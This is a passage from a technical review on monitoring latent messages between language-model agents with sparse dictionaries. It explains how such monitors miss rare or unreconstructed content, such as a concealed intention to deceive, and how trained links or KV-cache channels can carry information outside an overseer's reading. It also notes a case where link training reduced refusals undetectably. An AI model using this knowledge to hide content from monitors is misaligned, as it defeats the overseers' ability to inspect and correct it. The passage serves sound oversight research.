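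*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the experiment that bears most directly on variance. Anthropic researchers computed a vector for each of many concepts and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. The researchers then swapped this part for another concept's in a task where the model had to name a member of a category. The other concept appeared among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Some advantage is expected, since the method selects directions for their effect on the model's words, but the gap is still striking given how little variance the J-space part holds. The experiment doesn't establish how much of that part an SAE would capture.

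High-variance directions can also matter little to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on behaviour after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 features for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

The reconstruction error can hold useful information too. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) tested this on a system that detects defects in images. With the original activations, the system scored 0.872 at telling defective images from normal ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing those activations with an SAE's reconstruction, which discards the error, lowered the score to 0.837.

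### Why the coverage figures don't combine

SharedSAE has an FVE of about 0.80, and 10.6% of its label-model pairs passed a strict test of clarity. Multiplying these figures to get 8.5% doesn't give the share of a hidden state that an overseer could read, because FVE is a share of variance, dominated by strong and often active features, whereas the pass rate counts labels equally, however often their features are active. The clear labels could cover much more than 8.5% of the variance if they belonged to the strongest features, and much less if they belonged to rare ones.

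To measure the unread share directly, researchers would have to label the whole dictionary and then reconstruct hidden states from the clearly labelled features alone. Ognev and colleagues labelled only 100 features. Separate SAEs did no better on the same test, so sharing the dictionary did not cause the low coverage.

Even with a label for every feature, the overseer couldn't assign each feature a percentage of a state, because the features' directions overlap. In the example, the contributions of features 1 and 2 have squared lengths of 4 and 1, but their sum has a squared length of 7.4. The other 2.4 comes from the overlap and belongs to neither feature. The same problem appears in SharedSAE. Adding each model's remaining features to those that all four models select raises the FVE from 0.725 to 0.803, but the remaining features alone have an FVE of −2.34, far worse than always guessing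 the average state.

Published figures for the unread part also come from different kinds of measurement. Shi and colleagues list three from Anthropic, of which only the first is a share of variance, like FVE:

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance of hidden states in Claude 3 Sonnet | SAEs explained at least 65% |
| Influence passing from input to output in an 18-layer model, traced through features | 39% passed through error terms |
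| Prompts for which tracing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a satisfying explanation | About a quarter, by the researchers' own judgement |

### What the reconstruction error contains

If the error were random noise, an overseer could perhaps ignore it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on publicly released SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the hidden state:

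ẽ = Bx + b

Engels and colleagues fitted a map from hidden states to SAE reconstruction error on 150,000 states and tested it on 97,000 others. A map like this can't predict noise, but it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. Some of that could have been shrinkage, where the reconstruction points the right way but is too short. The predicted error would then point the same way as the state, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the measured similarity was around 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn large regions of the activation space.

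For an overseer, a predictable error is still unread. The map produces another vector of several thousand numbers, with no labels attached.

Wider dictionaries reduce mainly the predictable part. In the middle layers, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew, provided the number active at once did not change. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted share of unexplained variance with n features is

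U(n) = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

This gives an unexplained fraction of variance of about 0.31 for 16,384 features and 0.22 for about a million. Making the dictionary 64 times as large thus removes less than a third of the unexplained variance. On this curve, no dictionary gets below 0.186, though that limit is extrapolated rather than proven. Allowing more active features also lowers the unpredictable part, but it gives the overseer a longer list to read for every state.

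Larger dictionaries tend to do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. A larger dictionary may therefore help least with the messages that the smaller one reconstructed worst.

Engels and colleagues also tried a slower, more thorough search for the best feature strengths, which cut the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier components of the model accounted for up to about 10% of the error. New SAEs trained on the error itself left 54% of the predictable part and 59% of the unpredictable part unexplained.

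When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. This is an average over ordinary text, so a small component could still have a large effect on a particular answer.

Theory suggests that further training would not fix some omissions. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), an optimal dictionary can stably leave a concept in the error if the concept varies widely while each of the dictionary's features is inactive. The paper also describes how content can be lost inside a feature that the overseer does read. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, an optimal dictionary with a dog feature has to mix the labrador direction into that feature. The reconstruction then looks more accurate, but the overseer reads only "dog".

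### When one direction dominates the score

In some models, a few enormous values, called massive activations, put most of the variance along a single direction. A poor reconstruction can look almost perfect if it reproduces these values accurately. But they can be nearly the same whatever the text is about, so reproducing them may recover little of a message's content.

Let w be that direction's share of the variance. The unexplained share U then splits into two parts:

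U_total = w × U_dominant + (1 − w) × U_rest

If the dictionary rebuilds the dominant direction almost exactly, the first term is close to zero and

U_rest ≈ U_total / (1 − w)

With w = 0.99 and an FVE of 0.997, only 0.3% of the total variance is unexplained, but that is 0.003 / 0.01 = 30% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Real cases can be worse. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

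To fix this, they subtract the dominant component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. They also tested this method on crosscoders, using four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. The table compares a standard crosscoder with one trained without the dominant component.

| Pair of activations | Top 50 features that recur in another run | Unexplained variance outside the dominant direction |
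|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.7% → 91.3% | 36.6% → 27.5% |
| Identical, but with the dominant component doubled in one | 3.7% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 30.5% |
| Two different layers | 2.7% → 93.0% | 35.0% → 27.4% |
| Two stages of training | 2.7% → 93.0% | 35.6% → 28.3% |

In the standard crosscoders, almost none of the features ranked as most important recurred when training started from a different point. An overseer who labelled those features first would have spent the effort mostly on features specific to one training run. Neither rescaling each input nor removing a random direction solved the problem. Even with the remedy, more than a quarter of the remaining variance stayed unexplained. All four pairs come from one model, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for a Llama model paired with a Qwen model.

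SharedSAE's FVE is not inflated in this way, because its four models lack such outliers at the layer used. The amount of inflation varies widely among other published dictionaries. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, the unexplained share was typically about 99 times as large outside the dominant direction as it was overall. The two shares were nearly equal after Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of states with extreme lengths.

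Skipping the first token reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen2.5-7B was still 99.7%. An overseer should therefore ask for each model's FVE with the dominant direction removed.

### Why averages hide rare content

An FVE can also be misleading when no single direction dominates. Suppose a concept appears in one hidden state in 10,000 and accounts for a fifth of the variation in that state. Leaving the concept out of the dictionary lowers the FVE by 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.00002, for example from 0.80 to 0.79998. No one would notice the difference, even if the concept were an intention to deceive. Training has the same weakness because it minimises average error, which learning the concept would barely reduce.

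Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect with artificial activations whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The most common feature appeared in about one state in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 entries.

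All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Real features are probably more correlated than these independent random directions, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But the experiment shows that a dictionary can reach a respectable FVE and still miss most of the features.

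The same researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.79 for explained variance and 0.87 for feature interpretability, compared with 0.85 and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Good scores on both measures are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the concepts the model uses. Training does add something, though. Shi and colleagues cite a more specific test in which SAEs with random directions were much worse at controlling how GPT-2 completes a certain type of sentence.

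Rare features make up much of a shared dictionary. In SharedSAE, 19,190 of the 32,768 features were active on fewer than one position in 1,000 in every model. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare tokens.

A dictionary can also miss a concept even when it contains the right feature. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment with 22 features whose directions closely matched the true ones. In a well-trained dictionary, two of these features stayed inactive whenever their concepts were present, and in a degraded dictionary up to 17 did. An overseer would take that inactivity as evidence that the concept was absent.

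### What the size of the error can reveal

An overseer who has the sender's hidden state can compute the reconstruction error for each position instead of relying on an average. In the rare-concept example, leaving out the concept barely changes the FVE but could double the unexplained share of the one state that contains it, from 0.2 to 0.4.

The size of the error doesn't show what is missing, though. In the two-feature example, errors of (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all have length 1. For a receiver that uses only the second coordinate, the reading would be off by 0.8, 0 and 1 respectively.

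In the simple case where the receiver's decision depends on a weighted sum w·x of the state's coordinates, a reading error e can make the estimate of that sum wrong by at most ‖w‖‖e‖. A small error is therefore reassuring only if the overseer knows that the receiver is not very sensitive to it. A trained link makes that sensitivity harder to judge, because it can amplify a small component of the sender's state before the receiver uses it.

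A large error often reflects a difficult kind of text. Engels and colleagues used a linear formula to predict 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length from the hidden state. An overseer could therefore compare each error with the size expected for that kind of state, and investigate unusual errors rather than all large ones. Engels and colleagues did not test this as a way to monitor messages.

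Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, did test a warning signal based partly on the size of the error. Their score for a hidden state x is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here, s is the median squared error on the training data, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it is active. The first term rises when the reconstruction is poor, and the second rises when rare features are active. At strength 1, a feature that is active half the time adds nothing, while one that is active once in 1,000 examples adds about 6.9.

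They trained a small language model on children's stories without typos, then gave it stories with typos in half the words. The average score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text. The signal can therefore be used to detect a change in a large batch of text, but it would often be unreliable for a single message.

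The method also depends on the type of dictionary. Suresh and colleagues used only SAEs that let the number of active features vary, because unfamiliar text tends to activate more features. SharedSAE always activates 128 features, so an overseer using it could not use the count and would have to rely on the error and on which features are active.

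## Do messages between agents resemble the dictionary's training data?

A latent message can differ from a dictionary's training data far more than a misspelled story does. SharedSAE and the crosscoders were trained on hidden states that models computed at a chosen layer while processing text. An agent may send states from another layer, keys and values, or vectors that a link has transformed. According to Liu's survey, researchers have settled on text for final answers and justifications, and on latent messages for the steps in between. The messages that differ most from the training data therefore have no readable version.

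### Messages made from hidden states or caches

Interlat, the system that Du and colleagues tested on household chores, sends the last-layer hidden state for each token of a plan the sender has written. A small trained adapter transforms these vectors, and the receiver gets them as input, placed between two marker tokens, in place of word vectors. Without the adapter, a Qwen receiver's success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 4.1%, although the receiver still wrote fluently. In the compressed version, the sender feeds each last-layer state back in as its next input instead of writing a plan, and the 8 to 128 states produced this way become the message.

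*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, whose agents are all copies of one model and so need no link. Each agent reads its prompt and then takes up to 80 hidden steps, again using its last-layer state as the next input instead of choosing a word. The next agent receives the keys and values from every layer, for both the prompt and the hidden steps, and puts them in front of its own. Only the last agent writes text. Zou and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 14.6% and at least 70.8% fewer output tokens, but LatentMAS lowered average accuracy when Yang and colleagues held the prompts constant.

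### Translating a cache for a different model

A KV cache can't pass directly from one model to another because the models may differ in their number of layers, how they lay out keys and values, and how keys encode position. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an adapter to convert the cache. The sender reads a source text, such as a question, and generates no text. For each receiver layer, the adapter takes the sender layer at the same relative depth. If the sender has 36 layers and the receiver has 40, the receiver's layer 20 gets its content from the sender's layer 18.

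Both models encode position by rotating the keys. The adapter undoes the sender's rotation, converts each key and value with a small network, multiplies the results by a learned gate between 0 and 1, and applies the receiver's rotation to the keys. The receiver then generates its answer using the converted cache.

The adapter trains in two phases. For the first 30,000 steps, both models read the same text, and the adapter learns to reproduce the cache the receiver computes for itself. For the next 2,000 steps, it learns to make the receiver write correct solutions to mathematics and science questions. The receiver sees the question in only half of these examples, so the adapter has to learn to convey it.

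The main experiments used six pairings of Qwen3 models. With the question withheld from the receiver, the cache alone was enough to solve between 82% and 91% of a set of school mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues also connected two model families, with Mistral-7B as the sender and Qwen3-4B as the receiver. These are the accuracies when the receiver could see the question too:

| Benchmark | Qwen alone | Text message | Translated cache |
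|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.4% | 72.3% | 90.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 44.2% | 46.2% | 79.6% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 89.2% | 78.3% | 91.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 65.0% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 47.7% | 54.2% | 62.0% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 88.0% | 75.2% | 83.8% |

The adapter was trained on questions like those in the first three rows, and the text system had no comparable training, so this training may account for some of the gain. When Qwen could not see the question, the cache still beat text on those three benchmarks but did worse than text on the other three.

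### Sending a message through the image input

*Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sends messages through the part of a vision-language model's prompt reserved for image vectors. The sender runs for 1,024 steps, each time rescaling its hidden state to the typical length of a word vector and feeding it back in. An encoder turns the results into a block of 1,026 vectors with 512 numbers each. A linear map with a constant shift then converts the block to the coordinates of a reference model, so that all messages share a format. A second map converts the block to the receiver's coordinates, and a decoder uses it to alter the vectors of a dummy image. The receiver processes the altered vectors as it would those of any other image.

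Each model's encoder and decoder train separately on 3,000 short texts. The model first processes a text normally. It then receives only the altered image, and training pushes its final hidden state and next-token probabilities towards those from the normal pass. All the models then encode the same 300 texts, and a regression on the results gives the maps. Ten models would need ten encoder-decoder pairs and 18 maps, compared with 90 links if each model had a separate link to every other.

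Liu and colleagues compared this channel with text on nine benchmarks, using six teams drawn from four small models. Accuracy averaged 6.0 percentage points higher with the channel than with text, and the systems ran 1.69 times as fast. But for the team of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-VL-2B, average accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 54.5%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 80.8% to 76.2%.

The channel also transmits exact details poorly. In one test, Qwen read 17 question-and-answer pairs and Gemma had to pick the answer to one of the questions. Gemma was right 36% of the time with the latent message and 34% with a written note. A message of half a million numbers may therefore contain much less information than the sender has read.

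The four designs differ in size and in whether any text corresponds to the message:

| Design | Size of a message | Corresponding text |
|---|---|---|
| Interlat | About 440 vectors of 3,584 numbers for a full plan | The written plan, but none for a compressed message |
| LatentMAS | 73,728 numbers per position with Qwen3-4B | The prompt, but none for the hidden steps |
| Translated caches | 27 to 30 MB | The source text |
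| Vision Wormhole | 525,312 numbers, or 2.1 MB | None for the hidden steps |

### Where an overseer could read

An overseer with access to the sender can record its residual stream at the dictionary's own layer, whatever the agent later sends, and apply the shared dictionary through solo encoding. The recorded states best match the dictionary's training data when the sender is reading or writing ordinary text, as with Interlat's full plans and Chen and colleagues' caches. But this method reads only the sender's states, so it would miss anything the link removes, amplifies or adds. In the safety experiment by Huzaifa and colleagues, training the link made the solver less likely to refuse but did not change the planner's states, so reading the planner alone could not have revealed the problem.

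Once a link has converted a message, the vectors in transit belong to neither the sender's residual stream nor the receiver's dictionary layer. Neither model's encoder fits them, so the overseer would need a dictionary trained on the converted vectors. Pairwise links would need one dictionary per link. Vision Wormhole uses a common format, so one dictionary could in principle serve all the models, provided that equal vectors mean the same thing whichever model sent them.

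The evidence that messages between agents resemble the dictionary's training data is mixed. Liu and colleagues encoded 1,000 image captions with both Qwen and Gemma, averaged each message into one vector, and fitted maps between the two sets of vectors. After mapping, a caption's closest match in the other model's set was the same caption in 10% of cases, compared with 0.2% before mapping and 0.1% by chance. The maps help, but most messages were still closest to the wrong caption. Even a good dictionary for the channel would not show how the receiver uses the messages.

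Reading the receiver's hidden states after the message arrives is closest to the message's effect on the answer. In Interlat and Vision Wormhole, the message enters as input vectors, so the receiver computes a hidden state at each message position in every layer, and the shared dictionary's encoder for that model can read these states. A KV cache produces no hidden states at the message positions, because the receiver's attention uses the supplied keys and values directly. The overseer can read only the states at later positions, where the receiver has already mixed the message with its own prompt. A reading there would miss any content that the receiver has not yet used, and it comes too late to stop delivery, though the overseer could still hold back the answer.

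### States from a different layer

Dictionaries shared across several models usually read a middle or late layer. For example, the crosscoder in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) reads a reasoning model and its base model after layer 15. Interlat instead sends states from the last layer, immediately before the model scores the next token. Even within one model, a concept may have a different direction in the last layer, or that layer may already represent the words that express the concept rather than the concept itself.

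An overseer who can run the sender can easily avoid the mismatch by reading the layer the dictionary was trained on, but it is a problem for an overseer who has only the message. A crosscoder trained on several layers at once, such as those in *fmxcoders*, could include the last layer and learn directions for it. But a crosscoder encodes all its layers jointly, so applying it to the last layer alone brings back the problem of missing states.

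### Keys and values

A model computes the keys and values in its cache from the hidden state h that enters each attention layer. Leaving aside normalisation and the rotation for position,

k = W_K h and v = W_V h

In Qwen3-4B, h has 2,560 numbers. Each layer has eight groups of keys and values, with 128 numbers per key and 128 per value, or 2,048 in total. Because 2,048 is less than 2,560, different hidden states can give exactly the same keys and values in a layer.

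In the two-feature example, model A's state was (2.6, 0.8), with feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1. If the cache keeps only the first coordinate, 2.6, the overseer cannot tell whether feature 2 was active, because feature 1 alone at strength 2.6 would produce the same number.

All 36 layers together hold far more numbers than one hidden state, so a new encoder trained on whole caches might recover the features. Reading only a few layers is riskier. Chen and colleagues tested this by passing caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and setting some of the 288 groups to zero. When the receiver was given the question, ten groups gave 88.3% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. Ten random groups did just as well, which suggests that the receiver hardly needed the cache. When the receiver had only the cache, accuracy was still low with 150 groups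 and reached 83.4% with 250, compared with 88.0% with all 288. The content such a receiver needs therefore seems to be spread over much of the cache, and one layer has only eight groups.

### Vectors outside the usual range

A link can also produce vectors that the receiver would never compute from text, and this can cause severe failures when the transfer is untrained. Liu and colleagues tested one such transfer, a public adaptation of LatentMAS that passes hidden steps between different models. On 200 school mathematics problems, a team of Gemma and Qwen solved at most one, no matter how many hidden steps it took. The same team solved 158 with Vision Wormhole. Three outside language models assigned the failed answers extremely low probabilities, as they would to gibberish.

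Trained links avoid this collapse, but they can still send unusual vectors. The training loss for Vision Wormhole includes a term that keeps the injected changes about as large as ordinary image vectors, but the term doesn't control their direction. Interlat trains the receiver as well as the adapter, so the receiver's response to ordinary text may also move away from what the dictionary learned.

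An unfamiliar vector can activate a dictionary feature for a concept that isn't in the message. For example, the earlier measurement feature has a constant of −1.5. If a link adds the same component to every message, and that component contributes 2.0 to the feature, the strength is ReLU(2.0 − 1.5) = 0.5, so the overseer reads "measurement" in every message. A component that contributes −2.0 would hide the feature in messages that are about measurement.

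### Hidden steps with no text

A hidden step has no corresponding text that a second model could read, so a crosscoder has no second hidden state to train on. Passing the step through the link doesn't solve this, because the receiver's state then reflects its response to the converted message rather than an independent encoding of the same content.

Solo encoding removes the need for a second state, but its published tests used states computed from text, and hidden steps may differ. Zou and colleagues warn that a last-layer state fed back as input can fall outside the range of the model's usual inputs, so they add a correction matrix. Yang and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify a problem's subject from a hidden state. The first hidden step was nearly as informative as a state from text, but the gap widened with more steps, and information about finer subdivisions of a subject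 declined fastest.

If the dictionary finds few recognisable features at the fortieth hidden step, the step may contain little, or the dictionary may no longer fit the hidden states. The overseer can't tell which from the reading alone.

### What training a link rewards

These mismatches would matter less if training kept a message's features recognisable. Training for task success gives the link no reason to do so. The usual loss is

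L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, T(h), x)

where h stands for the sender's states, T for the link, x for the receiver's own prompt and y for the correct answer. The loss depends on the message T(h) only through the receiver's output. If adding some vector u to the message leaves that output unchanged, T(h) and T(h) + u are equally good, even if u switches a dozen dictionary features on or off. Nor does the loss preserve a feature that the training tasks never require, such as a sign of a harmful request when every task is mathematics.

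A frozen receiver limits this freedom, since the link has to use directions that already affect the receiver. This is some reason to expect familiar features in the receiver's later layers. If the receiver is trained too, as in Interlat, the adapter's output and the receiver's response can shift together towards directions that no text produces.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that adapters learned to carry useful messages for particular tasks, but initial attempts to reuse the adapters on other tasks without retraining produced no detectable benefit. This suggests that an adapter learns to send the information useful for its own task in a form specific to that task, though the experiment did not test whether a dictionary could read the messages.

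Some designs tie the message to text. Du and colleagues add a term that keeps the receiver's predictions close to those it would make from the written plan. Vision Wormhole matches one hidden state and one set of next-token probabilities, so content that affects neither can be lost. The first phase of Chen and colleagues' training is the strictest, because it compares every key and value in the receiver's cache with those from an ordinary reading of the text. Their translated caches are therefore the most likely of the converted messages to keep features that a dictionary would detect. However, the second phase drops this comparison, and even in the first phase the squared error gives little weight to rare content.

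### Two proposals for closing the gap

A developer could fit the dictionary to the messages by training it on recorded ones. They would run the agents on realistic work, save the sender's state behind each message vector and the receiver's state where that vector arrives, and train a crosscoder on these pairs along with ordinary text. This doesn't require a text version of the messages. The crosscoder might also show which features the link loses, since a lost feature would have a direction in the sender but little or none in the receiver.

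Pairing is straightforward for the link that Huzaifa and colleagues built, which puts each of up to 80 planner vectors in its own slot. At 80 vectors per message, matching the 3.9 million positions used to train SharedSAE would take about 49,000 messages. Vision Wormhole blends its hidden steps together, so the developer could pair only whole messages. With a KV cache, there are no receiver states at the message positions to pair. Labelling would also be harder than usual because the examples that activate a feature most strongly would be vectors, so a labeller would have to infer the meaning from the sender's prompt and the receiver's reply. The developer would have to record, train and label again after any change to the link.

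The other proposal is to keep the labelled dictionary frozen and attach the channel as if it were another model, as Ognev and colleagues did with Qwen3.5. Each training pair consists of a text and the message produced from it. The original models process the text to supply the feature strengths, and a new encoder learns to find the same features in the message. Interlat's written plans, the source texts of translated caches and the short texts used to train Vision Wormhole could all supply the texts for these pairs. For Vision Wormhole, the encoder would have to predict features for the whole text, because individual message vectors do not correspond to individual words.

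This would preserve the labels, but the encoder would learn only from messages that have a text, and the overseer most needs it for messages that have none. Asking the sender to write out its hidden steps afterwards would produce more pairs, but the words might not match the steps. As with any new model, the frozen dictionary would also have no entry for content found only in messages. Recorded messages could help reveal this problem. If the attached encoder and decoder reconstructed them much worse than messages made from text, the overseer would know not to trust the labels for recorded messages.

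Both ideas are proposals with no known tests. A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 also found no study that had applied a jointly trained cross-model dictionary to messages between different language models. The closest study it found was *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (Wu and Zhu, 2026), which fitted an ordinary SAE, without labels, to Vision Wormhole messages between one pair of models.

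## What have sparse codes of agents' messages revealed?

Wu and Zhu are among the few researchers who have tried to find out what agents' internal messages contain. Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, compared text messages with hidden states and with sparse codes, which list the strengths of an SAE's active features. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, analyses a system of four agents that exchange hidden states. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, built ThoughtComm, which encodes the states of all its agents together.

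An overseer wants to know what a message means, but most of the measurements in these studies answer other questions:

| Measurement | Question it answers | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Can a shorter code rebuild the message? | Wenzel; Wu and Zhu |
| Separability | Can a classifier identify a concept, task or role from the message? | Wenzel; *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* |
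| Task benefit | How well does the receiver do with the message? | Wenzel; Wu and Zhu; Zheng and colleagues |
| Identifiability | Would any good fit recover the same underlying variables? | Zheng and colleagues, on synthetic data |
| Readable meaning | Can a person say what a feature stands for? | Wenzel, for a large group of features taken together |

### Text replaces most of the features

Wenzel hypothesized that language models represent complex concepts in ways that text cannot fully express. The first test used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a label from a message. Probes identified the concept from the sparse codes with 99.4% accuracy, even though the codes were 28 times smaller than the full hidden states. Their accuracy from text was 80.4%.

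Some loss is unavoidable because each token can convey only a limited number of bits. *StateBridge* (2026), which proposes a way to align agents' hidden states without training, puts the limit for a 64-token message at roughly 1,101 bits, given a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. This limit doesn't show whether any of the lost information was useful.

Wenzel then tracked individual features and found that a round trip through text replaced 88% of a message's SAE features with different ones. It is roughly as if a message with features 12, 40 and 77 came back with features 12, 95 and 203, and no threshold would recover 40 and 77. If text had only weakened the original features, say from strengths of 5, 4 and 3 to 2, 1.5 and 1, a more sensitive reading would still detect all three.

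Yet the missing features didn't seem to affect task performance. On tasks involving concepts across languages, the latent channel matched text but never beat it, and adding latent features to a text message didn't help. Wenzel concluded, contrary to the original hypothesis, that the missing features mostly or entirely encode surface form, meaning how something is expressed rather than the content a task requires.

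This is awkward for an overseer who reads a message by listing its active features. If the 88% figure held for SharedSAE, about 113 of the 128 active features would change when the same content passed through text, even though the receiver might do its task equally well. An alarm that counted the differences between two lists would go off constantly. Much of the list would also describe wording, which fits the labels Ognev and colleagues obtained, most of which were for particular words, phrases or grammar. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* likewise found that specialised features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B follow syntax more than meaning.

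Features aren't tied to spelling, though. *One Language, Two Scripts* used Serbian, which people write in either Latin or Cyrillic letters. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens, but they activated highly overlapping features in Gemma models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This is compatible with Wenzel's result, because changing the script preserves the words and their order, whereas a model that puts a hidden state into text generates its own phrasing.

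An overseer also cannot simply delete the surface features. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on a large share of tokens and concluded that they have functional roles in the model's computation. Some track position or part of speech, some promote words that start with a particular letter, and others regulate how uncertain the model's next prediction is.

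The inference from "no benefit on these tasks" to "surface form" is also weaker for an overseer than for an engineer, because a test about concepts would not reveal the loss of a feature that affects refusals. Huzaifa and colleagues showed with trained links that task scores can improve while safety gets worse. Wenzel calls for harder tasks that draw on complex concepts, mainly to find out where latent messages have an advantage. An overseer would also want tasks that the agents should refuse.

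### A match between models is not a match between features

Wenzel also compared sparse codes from two model families, Llama and Mistral, after a Procrustes alignment. Given matched pairs of vectors xᵢ and yᵢ from the two models, this method finds the rotation or reflection R that minimises

Σ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

After alignment, the nearest code in the other model was the correct match 92% of the time. The strength of this result depends on the number of candidates. In the retrieval tests in *LatBridge* (2026), a study of replacing one model with another in latent-communication systems, guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time with 200 candidates and 2.5% with 40. With any chance rate about that low, 92% is strong evidence that the two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

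The retrieval score doesn't measure how much of each message the alignment preserved, because retrieval succeeds if the right match has a cosine similarity of 0.5 and every other candidate has 0.4 or less. The linear alignment lowered performance by 3 to 10 percentage points, and nonlinear methods reduced the loss.

A rotation can also mix features. A 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0), a code with only feature 1 active, into (0.71, 0.71), an equal blend of two features in the second model. Retrieval could still work perfectly, because rotation preserves the distances between codes, but the label of feature 1 would not fit either feature in the second model. A crosscoder avoids this by giving a concept the same index in both models.

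### What a classifier can find

Probes also did well in *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, which tested four agents on mathematical reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and code generation. A linear classifier identified the task a hidden state came from and the agent that produced it with almost perfect accuracy.

An overseer would already know both facts. Agents with different roles have different prompts, and code looks different from a science question, so a classifier could succeed by detecting traces of the prompt. Other evidence has the same problem. *LatBridge* reports that a probe could predict which of four clusters a task belonged to, but the clusters came from word statistics of the task text. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines latent and text messages, plots latent tokens from five datasets along the directions in which they vary most, and infers that the tokens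 encode "task-specific semantics". But the plot is equally consistent with tokens that reflect only each dataset's vocabulary or format.

A finer distinction makes a harder test. The classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained, which did worse as hidden steps accumulated, had to identify the field of a graduate-level science question (physics, chemistry or biology) or its subfield. These are the scores for the planner running on Qwen3-8B, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives every class equal weight:

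| Input to the probe | Field | Subfield |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros (no information) | 22 | 6 |
| First state, text messages | 89 | 44 |
| First state, latent messages | 89 | 47 |
| First 20 states, text messages | 95 | 62 |
| First 20 states, latent messages | 62 | 23 |

With text, by contrast, more states helped. Both probes had the same number of inputs, so the larger input alone can't explain the fall with latent messages. Near-perfect recognition of "mathematics" or "code" is therefore weak evidence that a message still holds the details an overseer would ask about. Yang and colleagues add that a probe may find information that the receiver's own computation can't use.

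In the workshop paper, information about whether an answer was correct peaked in the middle layers of the agents' models. Single agents working alone had the same signal, so it comes from the base model rather than from collaboration. This control may be the paper's most useful result for oversight. An overseer might use the signal as a warning of wrong answers, and could read it without access to any message. A system like Interlat, which sends last-layer states, may transmit a weaker version of the signal than the middle layers contain.

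*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* also found that the agents' states were highly redundant with one another and that most of the representation space was effectively unused. If agents mostly duplicate one another's information, messages between them should add little. *On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* found this in mathematics and science, where a system with no transfer between agents did as well as the full system or better.

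The evidence on coding tasks is less consistent. The same paper reports that agents collaborating through latent messages did better than single agents, though agents collaborating through text did substantially better than either. Yang and colleagues found that latent messages lowered accuracy on a Python benchmark from 75.4% for a single Qwen3-8B model to 26.5%. They traced much of the loss on coding tasks to invalid or unparsable programs.

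### Four features per position

Wu and Zhu measured how far they could compress the messages that Vision Wormhole sends through a model's image input. They collected 8,700 messages between Qwen3.5-9B and LFM2.5-VL-1.6B, a small vision-language model from Liquid AI. A planner, a critic and a refiner each produced one message per question, with questions drawn from nine benchmarks. Wu and Zhu then trained SAEs with 4,096 features on these messages, without changing the agents or the channel.

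Wu and Zhu tested the codes by replacing each message with its reconstruction and letting the receiver continue. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks and two individual results. They left the other two benchmarks out of the average because both were very small and the system solved none of their problems with the original messages.

| Features per position | Message size | Relative error | Mean accuracy | Science (GPQA) | Code (HumanEval+) |
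|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 2,052 KB | 0 | 49.85% | 27.78% | 39.63% |
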